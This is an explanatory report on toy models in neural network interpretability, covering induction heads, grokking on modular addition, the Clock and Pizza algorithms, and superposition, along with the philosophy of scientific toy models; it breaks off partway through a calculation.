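# Toy models in interpretability: how small networks produced its concepts, and whether AI agents can design new ones

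## What a toy model is and what makes one informative

In neural network research, a toy model is a small network, usually trained on invented data, that a researcher builds to show one phenomenon simply enough to be understood completely. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute, use toy models because the networks they care about most, large language models, are too big to analyze completely. Several concepts they now apply to large models came from toy models.

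### Neurons, transformers and features

A neural network is a calculation made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function to produce its activation. In toy models that function is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and no bias, inputs of 3 and 1 give an activation of 5, while inputs of 1 and 3 give a total of −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next.

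A training algorithm sets the weights of a large network. The developer chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and the algorithm changes all the weights in small steps to lower this number. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design this process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

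Large language models are transformers, and their loss measures how well they predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A transformer keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for every token in the text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe these vectors as a residual stream, a shared channel to which every part of the network adds something. If h is the stream at the start of a layer, the layer does two things in turn:

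h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The attention step consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more of the second position's value the head copies to the first. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is an ordinary layer of neurons that works on each position separately. The heads and MLPs only add to the vector, so the final vector is the starting vector plus one contribution from each of them, apart from a rescaling step that researchers usually absorb into the neighbouring weights. Researchers can therefore examine what a single head contributed.

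The activations of a layer with 500 neurons are 500 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space of 500 dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of the colour blue, and researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in that space. They measure how strongly a feature is present by projecting the activations onto its direction, and they can strengthen it artificially by adding more of that direction. Barez and colleagues treat this linear picture as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable piece of the computation, such as two attention heads where the second uses the output of the first.

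A feature's direction may or may not align with a single neuron. We have some reason to expect alignment inside an MLP, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. The residual stream has no such special axes, so a feature could point in any direction.

### The puzzle of polysemantic neurons

Interpretability would be much easier if each neuron corresponded to one feature, and around 2020 much of the work studied networks one neuron at a time. In March of that year, *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) proposed three claims as a foundation for the study of circuits: networks contain meaningful features, interpretable circuits connect these features, and similar features and circuits appear across different models. It also reported that many neurons that looked mysterious at first turned out to have a simple explanation.

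Others did not. *Zoom In* describes "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to several unrelated inputs, as a major challenge. If a neuron in an image classifier responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, a researcher can't tell from its activation alone which of the two is in the picture. Circuits are harder to interpret too, since a large weight from this neuron to a later one might be there because of the cats, the cars or both. Sharkey and colleagues trace reports of polysemantic neurons in image networks back to 2015, five years before *Zoom In*. They also cite similar findings from neuroscience and add that attention heads are polysemantic too.

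Nobody could say why training produced polysemantic neurons. One possible explanation, which became known as superposition, was that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share them. But a polysemantic neuron alone is not evidence of such a shortage. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. To check for a shortage in a real network, a researcher would have to count its features and compare the count with the number of neurons, but no one has a list of the true features of an image classifier, let alone a language model. A toy model makes the comparison possible because the researcher chooses the features.

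### What is and is not a toy model

The term "toy model" is older than its use in machine learning. Sjölin Wirling (2021), in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, defines toy models in science as very abstract, simple and highly idealised models, with examples from economics and biology such as equations for the numbers of predators and prey. Neural toy models fit this definition, but they are easy to confuse with three close relatives.

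A small language model trained on real text is not a toy model by default. Nobody knows which features the text contains, so most of the difficulty of interpreting a large model remains. The boundary is not sharp, though. Researchers first worked out induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated pattern) in small transformers trained on real text, and this report counts those as toy models because they were simple enough to analyze almost completely.

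Sharkey and colleagues describe methods that translate a simple known program directly into the weights of a network, called a compiled network, which implements exactly that program. This gives a more thorough ground truth than a trained toy model, because the researcher knows the mechanism as well as the data. Compiled networks are therefore useful for testing interpretability tools. If a method for finding circuits misses the circuit that someone put there, the method has failed. Compiled networks can't show what training tends to produce, because they aren't trained.

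A synthetic benchmark is a set of networks or data with known answers that researchers use to rank interpretability methods. A toy model is meant to show how some effect comes about, though some toy models have become part of benchmarks.

### How an unrealistic model can teach anything

One could reasonably doubt that a network of a few neurons, trained on made-up numbers, can teach us anything about a language model. Economists have faced the same doubt about their own models for decades. Philosophers of science have examined it particularly through a model of a segregated city that the economist Thomas Schelling published versions of in 1971 and 1978.

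Sugden (2000) describes Schelling's model in *Credible Worlds*. Pennies and dimes are scattered over an eight-by-eight grid, at most one to a square, with some squares left empty. A coin is content if at least a third of the coins on the squares around it, including diagonals, are of its own kind. A coin with eight neighbours can therefore be content when five are of the other kind. Each discontented coin moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content, even if this makes other coins discontented, and the moves continue until every coin is content. The coins nevertheless end up in sharply separated blocks, a result Sugden found repeatedly when he ran the procedure on a computer with various settings. Other accounts of the model use a threshold of one half, and Schelling encouraged readers to vary the rule.

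Schelling's coin model can change what people believe is necessary for segregation, although no city works like the model and Schelling did not claim that one does. Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, defines learning from a model as a change in one's confidence in a hypothesis, where the model justifies the change. He writes that before Schelling, people widely believed that racist preferences were a necessary cause of segregation. The model produces segregation from a weaker preference, not to be in the minority, which gives anyone who held that belief a reason to be less confident in it. One case of an effect without its supposed cause is enough to refute the claim that the cause is necessary. A policy maker might act differently as a result. But the model shows only that segregation *might* arise in this way, and more models like it would not establish why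 a particular city, such as Baltimore, is segregated.

Sugden himself wants somewhat more than this. He argues that people use what they know about Baltimore and Philadelphia to draw conclusions about Cleveland, although these cities differ in countless ways. He thinks a model city supports the same kind of inference if it could have been real, just as the events of a good realistic novel could have happened. He admits that such inferences are inductive and that no one has really succeeded in justifying induction. Mäki (2009), in *MISSing the World*, considers the board less of an invention. He argues that Schelling's assumptions neutralise other causes, such as zoning and income differences, to isolate one causal connection between preferences and residential patterns.

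Sjölin Wirling objects to relying on credibility at all. The story in *The Minority Report*, where the police arrest people for crimes that clairvoyants have foreseen, is coherent but may be impossible. If coherence is all that credibility means, a credible model can be impossible too. Modellers need background knowledge to rule such cases out, and she finds that the defenders of credible models have not specified which knowledge or how modellers acquire it.

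I think it is fair to say that neural toy models escape this objection more easily than economic ones.

The coins represent people, but a toy network is itself a neural network, with weights produced by ordinary training. Anything that happens in it is therefore possible for a neural network. This doesn't show that the same effect occurs in large models. A language model may lack the condition that caused the effect in the small network, or some other cause may outweigh it.

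Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, describe the same gap as one between two kinds of explanation. A how-possibly explanation shows how a phenomenon could occur, and a how-actually explanation identifies the mechanism that actually produces it. In their case, human language, if a language model learns a grammatical pattern without any innate constraint, that counts against the claim that the constraint is necessary, but it doesn't show how children learn the pattern. For a how-actually explanation, they require that the model broadly predict human behaviour from the same type of input and that its internals correspond in some meaningful way to the human mechanism. By the same reasoning, a toy model gives a how-actually explanation of a language model only once researchers have found both the effect and the mechanism in the language model.

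### Five criteria

Interpretability has no agreed checklist for a good toy model. The arguments above suggest five criteria: a known ground truth, a setting that switches the effect on and off, a quantity to measure, a result that could have turned out differently, and a prediction for large models.

Ground truth comes first because large models lack it. A researcher who generates the inputs knows every feature in them and how often each occurs, and so can check whether a claim about what the network represents is correct. With a language model, such a claim may only be plausible, and Sharkey and colleagues list several convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false.

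The case for a switch is clearest in the other model that Sugden discusses, George Akerlof's 1970 used-car market. Every car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner, so all of them ought to change hands. But only the owner knows how good a car is. At a price p, owners offer only the cars that are worth p or less to them. If quality is spread evenly from zero upwards, the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and therefore three quarters of p to a buyer, so buyers decline. This holds at every price, and trade stops. Akerlof then works out a second market in which neither side knows the quality of a given car, and trade goes ahead. From the first market alone, a reader couldn't tell which of its many odd assumptions had stopped trade. Comparing the two points to unequal information as the cause.

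Comparing the two settings requires a number. On Schelling's board, it could be the average share of a coin's neighbours that are of its own kind, before and after the moves. For polysemantic neurons, it could be how many of the known features activate each neuron. Such a number is more useful for checking the claim than a picture of the finished network, though the picture is often more persuasive.

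The fourth criterion guards against rigging. Sugden complains of economic models whose assumptions look "cobbled together to generate predetermined results". A neural network is easy to rig in the same way, because a researcher can write the weights by hand or add a term to the loss that directly rewards the effect. Handwritten weights prove that a network can do the job that way, but they are not evidence that training would find the same solution. To find that out, the researcher has to train the network and accept the result.

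Schelling's board does worst on the last criterion. Sugden remarks that neither Schelling nor Akerlof proposes an explicit, testable hypothesis, although the board comes close, since its boundaries shift while the segregation persists, as in real cities. Neural toy models should do better, because researchers can measure the activations inside a large model but have no comparable access to a housing market. Unless a toy model makes a prediction that could fail in a large model, it remains a how-possibly explanation. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that a field that studies only small toy models risks rewarding methods that do not generalise to the settings that matter for safety.

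### Designing a toy model and analysing one

These are criteria for designing a toy model, which is a different task from analysing one. Sharkey and colleagues divide analysis into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. This can be hard, but it starts with a finished network, and in a toy model the proposals can be checked against the ground truth.

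Before there is a network to train, the designer has to notice an unexplained effect in large models, guess at its cause, and decide which data would let that cause act, what to leave out, and which number to measure the effect by. The designer has no known correct answers to check these choices against. A badly designed toy model still trains well and may be easy to analyse, but nobody learns anything about other networks from it. Schelling thought of turning a question about American housing into one about coins and a threshold. After that, Sugden needed only a computer program to confirm that the coins separate.

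## Small transformers, 2021 to 2023: induction heads and modular addition

Like Schelling, the designers of the first toy transformers had to decide what to leave out. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers with no MLPs and at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, a large language model of the time. They also dropped the biases and the rescaling step, but considered those changes superficial. Removing the MLPs was a much bigger change, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they called it a major weakness of their work. They did it partly because they had had much less success understanding MLPs than attention. These simplifications let them write everything the network computes as a short sum and read each term off the weights.

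### Transformers with no layers and with one

A transformer with no layers consists of two matrices. The embedding W_E turns a token into a vector, and the unembedding W_U turns a vector into logits, which are scores for each possible next token. If t is the current token, written as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that token's place, the logits are W_U W_E t. Information can't move between positions, so the model can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The product W_U W_E also appears in the equation for every larger transformer, because the residual stream carries each token's embedding directly to the output.

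One attention layer adds a term for every head h:

logits(i) = W_U W_E t(i) + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i, j) M_h t(j)

Here A_h(i, j) is the share of its attention that head h, at position i, gives to position j. These shares come from the QK circuit, which is Elhage and colleagues' name for a matrix built from the head's query and key weights. The matrix M_h is the OV (output and value) circuit, which determines how a token changes the prediction once the head attends to it. It is the product W_U W_OV W_E, where W_OV combines the head's value and output weights. When the attention shares are held fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so it is reasonable to study the two circuits separately.

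Each circuit is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Together they produce what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns of three tokens with a gap after the first. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", a head might raise the score of "mind". Most heads use much of their capacity for copying, which makes a token that has appeared once more likely to appear again. By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

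Splitting the tables also explains a kind of mistake that would be baffling from the outputs alone. Suppose one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit connects "keep" with "in" and "at", and its OV circuit connects "keep" with "mind" and "bay". The head cannot link "in" to "mind" only, so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

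Whether this counts as fully understanding a one-layer model depends on what "fully understanding" means. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding to that of someone who can query a large database. They know how the model works, but nobody could keep all its contents in mind.

### How two heads form an induction head

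In a two-layer transformer, heads in the second layer can use what heads in the first layer wrote into the residual stream. They can use it in their queries, in their keys or in their values. In the small model that Elhage and colleagues analysed in detail, the important connections ran through the keys, and their main product was the induction head. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head predicts "B". It works as follows for the sequence A B … A:

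1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends, at every position, to the token just before. At B, it therefore adds to B's vector the information that the preceding token was A.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its key at B from this added information rather than from B itself. The key at B now stands for "comes after A".
3. At the final A, the head's query stands for "A". It matches the key at B, so the head attends to B.
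4. The head's OV circuit copies what it attends to, which raises the logit of B.

A one-layer model can't do this because its key at B depends only on B and B's position. A head at the final A could at best find the earlier A, and copying that token would predict A again.

The procedure works for any A and B, even if they never occur together in ordinary text. Elhage and colleagues tested this by repeating a sequence of completely random tokens three times and checking where the heads attended. Because the sequence repeated, they knew which token came next. The induction heads still attended to the right tokens, even though nothing the model had learned about English could help. The weights also supported the explanation. If it is correct, an induction head's QK circuit should match tokens with themselves and its OV circuit should copy them, and all the induction heads scored extremely high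 on both.

Chris Olah, one of the researchers, later published a correction because a bug in their software had affected the diagram of how strongly the heads were connected. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Testing induction heads in larger models

Work on attention-only transformers led to the testable prediction that larger models also contain induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, along with the bolder hypothesis that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions with more text in its context, without a change to its weights. They measured it by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a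 text than on the 50th.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines induction heads by their behaviour, because they couldn't be identified from the weights of models with MLPs. An induction head is one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. The paper examines 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, at many points in training.

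In-context learning improved suddenly in every model with more than one layer. Early in training it lowered the loss by less than 0.15 nats (the unit of the loss). After a short window it lowered the loss by about 0.4 nats, and it stayed at that level. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the overall loss curve. The one-layer model developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

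Individual predictions changed as one would expect. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" on both earlier occasions. I think the second change is more telling, since many improvements could help with a repeated name, but few would cause this mistake.

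Two things that happen at the same time could still have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture in a way that makes induction heads easier to form. An induction head needs keys that contain information about the previous token, and normally an earlier head has to supply it. They instead let each head mix the key at a position with the key before it:

new key(j) = s · key(j) + (1 − s) · key(j − 1)

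Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The change is a good example of a switch because it targets the one ingredient that is missing according to the explanation.

The most direct evidence comes from ablation, which means removing part of a network and measuring what gets worse. In small attention-only models, nearly all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Removing induction heads from small models with MLPs also reduced in-context learning, but this result is harder to interpret because in-context learning could depend on attention and MLPs working together. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each full-scale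 training run, compared with 200 for the small models, so they could not tell as precisely whether two changes happened at the same time.

They acknowledged that this weakened their case. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational in large models. They also offered a plausible alternative, that the sudden change might be the point at which a model learns to connect heads across layers in general, and that induction heads might be only one result. Large models have many more heads than small ones, so other combinations of heads could matter more in them.

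Some induction heads in the largest model did more than copy. When shown the same sentence in English, French and German, one head attended to the word in an earlier language that corresponded to the next word of the translation. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, it gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type. Both heads also passed the test on random sequences. Perhaps they follow the same rule but match tokens by meaning rather than identity. These are a few selected examples, so they don't show how much of in-context learning works this way.

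*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports some of the missing ablations. It removed all the induction heads from language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, then tested the models on predicting synthetic token sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance. The largest did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. This is causal evidence from models far larger than the original toys, but it doesn't show how much induction heads contribute on ordinary text.

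A large model may show the same behaviour but use a different mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 can produce induction heads in a second way. In this version, the first head attends to the earlier A and copies its position to the final A. The second head then shifts this position forward by one and attends to the token there. Both versions satisfy the behavioural definition, so a researcher has to look inside a model to know which one it uses.

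To study why induction heads form so suddenly, researchers have simplified the toy model further. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used a minimal task and a modified transformer. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and observed that only three of these dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head. The time until it appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context should make it take roughly four times as long. The proof does not apply to ordinary transformers, but a relationship like this could be tested in them.

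### Grokking

In 2022, Power and colleagues reported another sudden change, now known as grokking. They trained small transformers on algorithmic tasks and found that a network could get every training example right, do badly on new examples for a long time, and then abruptly learn to get those right too. Researchers have since also seen jumps during training in toy models of superposition, and have set grokking as a task for AI agents.

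Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside one such network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Its task was modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number P, and giving the remainder. Clocks work like this with P = 12, where 7 + 8 = 15 leaves a remainder of 3. Nanda and colleagues used P = 113 and a one-layer transformer, this time with an MLP of 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and tested it on the rest.

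The network soon reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs while its test accuracy remained low. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Grokking depended on the amount of training data and on weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, it did not happen. With enough training pairs, the network improved on the training and test pairs at the same time.

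### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns addition into rotation around a circle. It does so at several frequencies k, and each frequency uses the angle w = 2πk/P. The embedding represents the inputs a and b by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which places each number on a circle. The attention heads and the MLP then combine these using the rules for adding angles:

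cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, as it always is for the correct answer. The network adds the scores from all its frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

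A clock face shows why it needs more than one frequency. Take P = 12 with a = 7 and b = 8. At k = 1, each hour is worth 30 degrees, so the inputs are at 210 and 240 degrees. Their sum is 450 degrees, one full turn plus 90, which is where 3 lies. The score of an answer c is cos(2πk(15 − c)/12):

| Answer c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
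| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer leads by only 0.13 out of 1, because its neighbours on the clock score almost as well. At k = 5, each step of one hour turns the angle by 150 degrees, so the same neighbours score badly. Adding the two scores gives the correct answer a lead of 1 out of 2. With P = 113, any single frequency would give a lead of only about 0.0015.

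The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. As evidence for their explanation, they showed that the matrix connecting the neurons to the output consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When they projected the neurons' activations onto those directions, they got the predicted functions of a + b, which explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

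They then changed the network to test whether it depended on these parts. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output significantly increased the loss. Removing everything except those frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing. Explanations of trained networks rarely pass tests this strict. The researchers chose the task, but the network learned the trigonometric method during training.

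### What happens before the jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could follow it through training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in performance. The restricted loss, calculated with only the five key frequencies left in the output, falls as the trigonometric method improves. The excluded loss, calculated on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, stays low as long as the network relies on memorised answers and rises once it relies on trigonometry.

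These measures divide training into three phases. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorises the training pairs and does not use the key frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network replaces memorised answers with the general method. The excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall, although performance on both training and test pairs hardly changes. From then until about 14,000 passes, weight decay removes the rest of the memorised solution, which needs larger weights than the general one. Test accuracy jumps only in this last phase. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised solution as noise that hampers the general one until this cleanup.

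So the sudden improvement follows a long period of gradual change that the usual measurements miss. This matters to people who worry that large models could acquire dangerous abilities without warning, but it doesn't yet give them a warning system. Computing either measure requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and Nanda and colleagues learned this only by analysing that network. They acknowledge that they can't predict when the sudden improvement will come, that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

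### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that neural networks do not always do modular addition by rotation. Small changes to the training settings or the initial weights could lead to a completely different algorithm, even with the same training data. Some networks used the rotation method Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Others used one they call the Pizza, and a network could also run several algorithms in parallel.

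The Pizza also starts with two points on a circle, but it uses the point halfway between them. On the clock face, the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 7.5. The pairs 1 and 2, and 0 and 3, also give the answer 3, and their midpoints lie in the opposite direction, towards 1.5. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can compute the answer from the line the midpoint is on. These lines cut the disc into slices, which is where the name comes from.

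At a given frequency, the Pizza's score for an answer c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)). The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.97 for 7 and 8 but 0 for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, whose midpoint is the centre and so has no direction. With P = 113, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close to opposite, and the network then has to rely on other frequencies. Researchers can tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the strength of the correct answer at each frequency depends on how far apart the inputs are, which happens only in the Pizza.

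A network that uses the Pizza can be just as accurate as one that uses the Clock, so accuracy can't reveal which algorithm a network has learned. A detailed analysis of one network also can't show which algorithm others use. Nanda and colleagues had repeated their analysis with different random seeds, depths, moduli and amounts of data, which is more than many studies do, and got broadly consistent results. They still missed the alternatives that Zhong and colleagues found by varying other settings. Researchers who make a claim about how networks in general solve a task should say which networks they tried.

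The circles have proved more robust than the methods for combining them. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of sparse frequencies in recurrent networks, which process their inputs one after another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that Nanda's transformers used between three and eight frequencies, while some networks without attention used every available one. It aims for a more abstract description that would cover the different circuits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies that training finds in two-layer networks to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some parts of a network succeed because their random initial weights happened to suit the task.

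### Trigonometry in language models

Language models are not trained on modular addition alone, but *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) presents evidence that they add using a version of the Clock. The models represent numbers on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. A number's position around the coil can encode something like its last digit, as on a circle, while its position along the spring's length shows roughly how large it is. Ordinary addition needs this information about size to distinguish 15 from 3, which share a position on a 12-hour clock.

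In the proposed mechanism, the model first represents a and b on helices. In the model the paper examines most closely, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then combine these into a helix for a + b, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into the output. At some layers, a helix for the sum with only 9 parameters described the model's internal state better than a general-purpose method with 27 dimensions. To see which components affect the answer, the paper also used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Two other language models also contained helices for the sum.

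This is encouraging for toy models, because the hypothesis came directly from the one-layer network. The evidence that the models represent the sum on a helix is stronger than the evidence for how they compute it. The main evidence for the Clock is the a + b helix itself, but a network that used midpoints, as the Pizza does, would also represent a + b on a circle, only with a strength that varies with a − b. Zhong and colleagues found both algorithms in tiny networks trained on the same data, so a similar representation of numbers in a large model isn't enough to show that it uses the Clock.

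### Nanda's case for toy language models

Neel Nanda, who worked on the attention-only transformers, the induction heads study and the modular addition network, has argued for studying toy language models, which are transformers with only a few layers, trained on text in the same way as large ones. Their inputs and outputs are easy to read, and there is less room in between for complicated processing. He takes seriously the objection that people ultimately care about large models, and one of his answers is that circuits from small models sometimes recur in large ones. His main example is induction heads, which he and his colleagues found in every model they looked at. Recognising induction heads also made it easier to understand a more complicated circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence.

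He also thinks that toy models teach researchers how to analyse transformers, for example by treating the residual stream as central and separating the QK and OV circuits. He is less certain about this benefit, because some techniques that work well in toy models seem to work less well in larger ones. He guesses that enough of the lessons carry over to justify a significant amount of work, provided researchers check carefully whether they do. Finding that they don't would also be informative.

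Induction heads fit this argument very well. Modular addition fits it less neatly because its progress measures are tied to one artificial task, but the idea of numbers on a circle gave researchers something specific to look for in language models. Elhage and colleagues had made little progress on MLPs. They suspected that superposition made the neurons so hard to interpret, but they could not test this on the attention-only transformers, which had no MLP neurons.

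## Toy models of superposition, 2022: storing more features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a network to test whether superposition happens. The network receives a list of invented numbers rather than text, compresses the list into a narrower layer, and is trained to reproduce the original. Each number stands for one feature, so the researchers could count how many features the narrow layer stored.

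### Older ideas about packing

The mathematics behind superposition was already well known. In a space of m dimensions, at most m directions can all be at right angles to each other, but the number that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with m. The field of compressed sensing studies when a long list of numbers can be recovered from a few weighted sums of them. This is often possible if most of the numbers are zero, but not in general. If at most k of n numbers are nonzero, the number of sums needed grows like k log(n/k), which can be much smaller than n.

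Neuroscientists had a related idea, the distributed code. Suppose a group of neurons has to represent sixteen items, made from four shapes and four colours. It could use sixteen neurons, one for each item; eight neurons, one for each shape and one for each colour; or four on-off neurons, which have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The four-neuron code fails when two items appear at once. People have called both the eight-neuron and four-neuron codes "distributed", but only the four-neuron code resembles superposition. In Elhage and colleagues' account, how often features occur together is central, an emphasis they hadn't seen in the neuroscience they knew.

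As far as Elhage and colleagues know, Arora and colleagues were the first to mention superposition in artificial networks, suggesting that the vector of a word with several meanings is a sum of vectors for the separate meanings. Researchers studying polysemantic neurons arrived at a similar idea. But this work showed only that networks *could* pack features this way, and nobody had an unambiguous case of ordinary training producing it.

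### The model

The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. It is convenient to write p = 1 − S for the probability that a feature is active. The network has m hidden dimensions, fewer than n, and computes

h = Wx, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction that stores feature i. To recover the feature, the network measures how far h points in that direction, adds a bias and applies ReLU. Written out for one feature, the output is

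x′_i = ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i).

The sum in the middle is the interference. It disappears if W_i is at right angles to the directions of all the other active features. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance I_i for each feature:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)².

These choices reflect three beliefs about real networks. Most features are rare; for example, most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King. There are many more useful features than neurons. And some features reduce the loss more than others.

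The network uses the same weights to compress and to recover, and *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains why. If the columns of W had length 1 and were all at right angles, Wᵀ would recover the input perfectly, so Wᵀ should be close to the best choice when the columns are almost at right angles. Reusing the weights also makes the result easy to read. The table WᵀW has a row and a column for each feature. A diagonal entry near 1 means that the network stores that feature, and an off-diagonal entry shows how strongly two features interfere.

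For a feature that the network doesn't store, the bias can output the feature's average value. For a stored feature, a negative bias can also push small amounts of interference below zero, where ReLU removes them.

### Why a linear network never uses superposition

Without the final ReLU, the network is linear, and superposition never pays. Saxe and colleagues (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, had worked out how networks without nonlinear functions learn. Elhage and colleagues adapted their result to get, up to constants,

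L ∼ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)².

"Toy Models of Superposition" calls the first sum feature benefit, which shrinks as the network stores more features. The second sum is interference, which grows when directions are not at right angles.

The simplest case that shows how the two balance has two equally important features and one dimension, so W_1 and W_2 are single numbers. With s = W_1² + W_2², the loss simplifies to 1 + (1 − s)². Storing one feature and ignoring the other gives s = 1 and the minimum loss of 1, and no way of sharing the dimension does better. Storing both at full strength in opposite directions, with weights 1 and −1, gives a loss of 2, the same as storing nothing. With more features, a linear network does best by storing the m most important ones. This is essentially principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that summarises data by the few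 directions in which it varies most.

ReLU changes the second sum. For an input with a single active feature of value 1, the loss becomes

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)².

If two directions point away from each other, W_j · W_i is negative and ReLU sets the interference to zero. A sufficiently negative bias can also remove small positive interference. The network still makes mistakes when several features are active together, but such inputs matter less as the features become rarer.

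### Two features in one dimension

A small calculation shows how rare the features have to be. The paper compares the same arrangements but does not include this arithmetic. In the calculation, two equally important features share one dimension, and each is active with probability p.

One option is to store the first feature perfectly and always output the mean of the second, which is p/2. The expected squared error is then the variance of the second feature. Its average square is p/3, so the cost is

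p/3 − p²/4.

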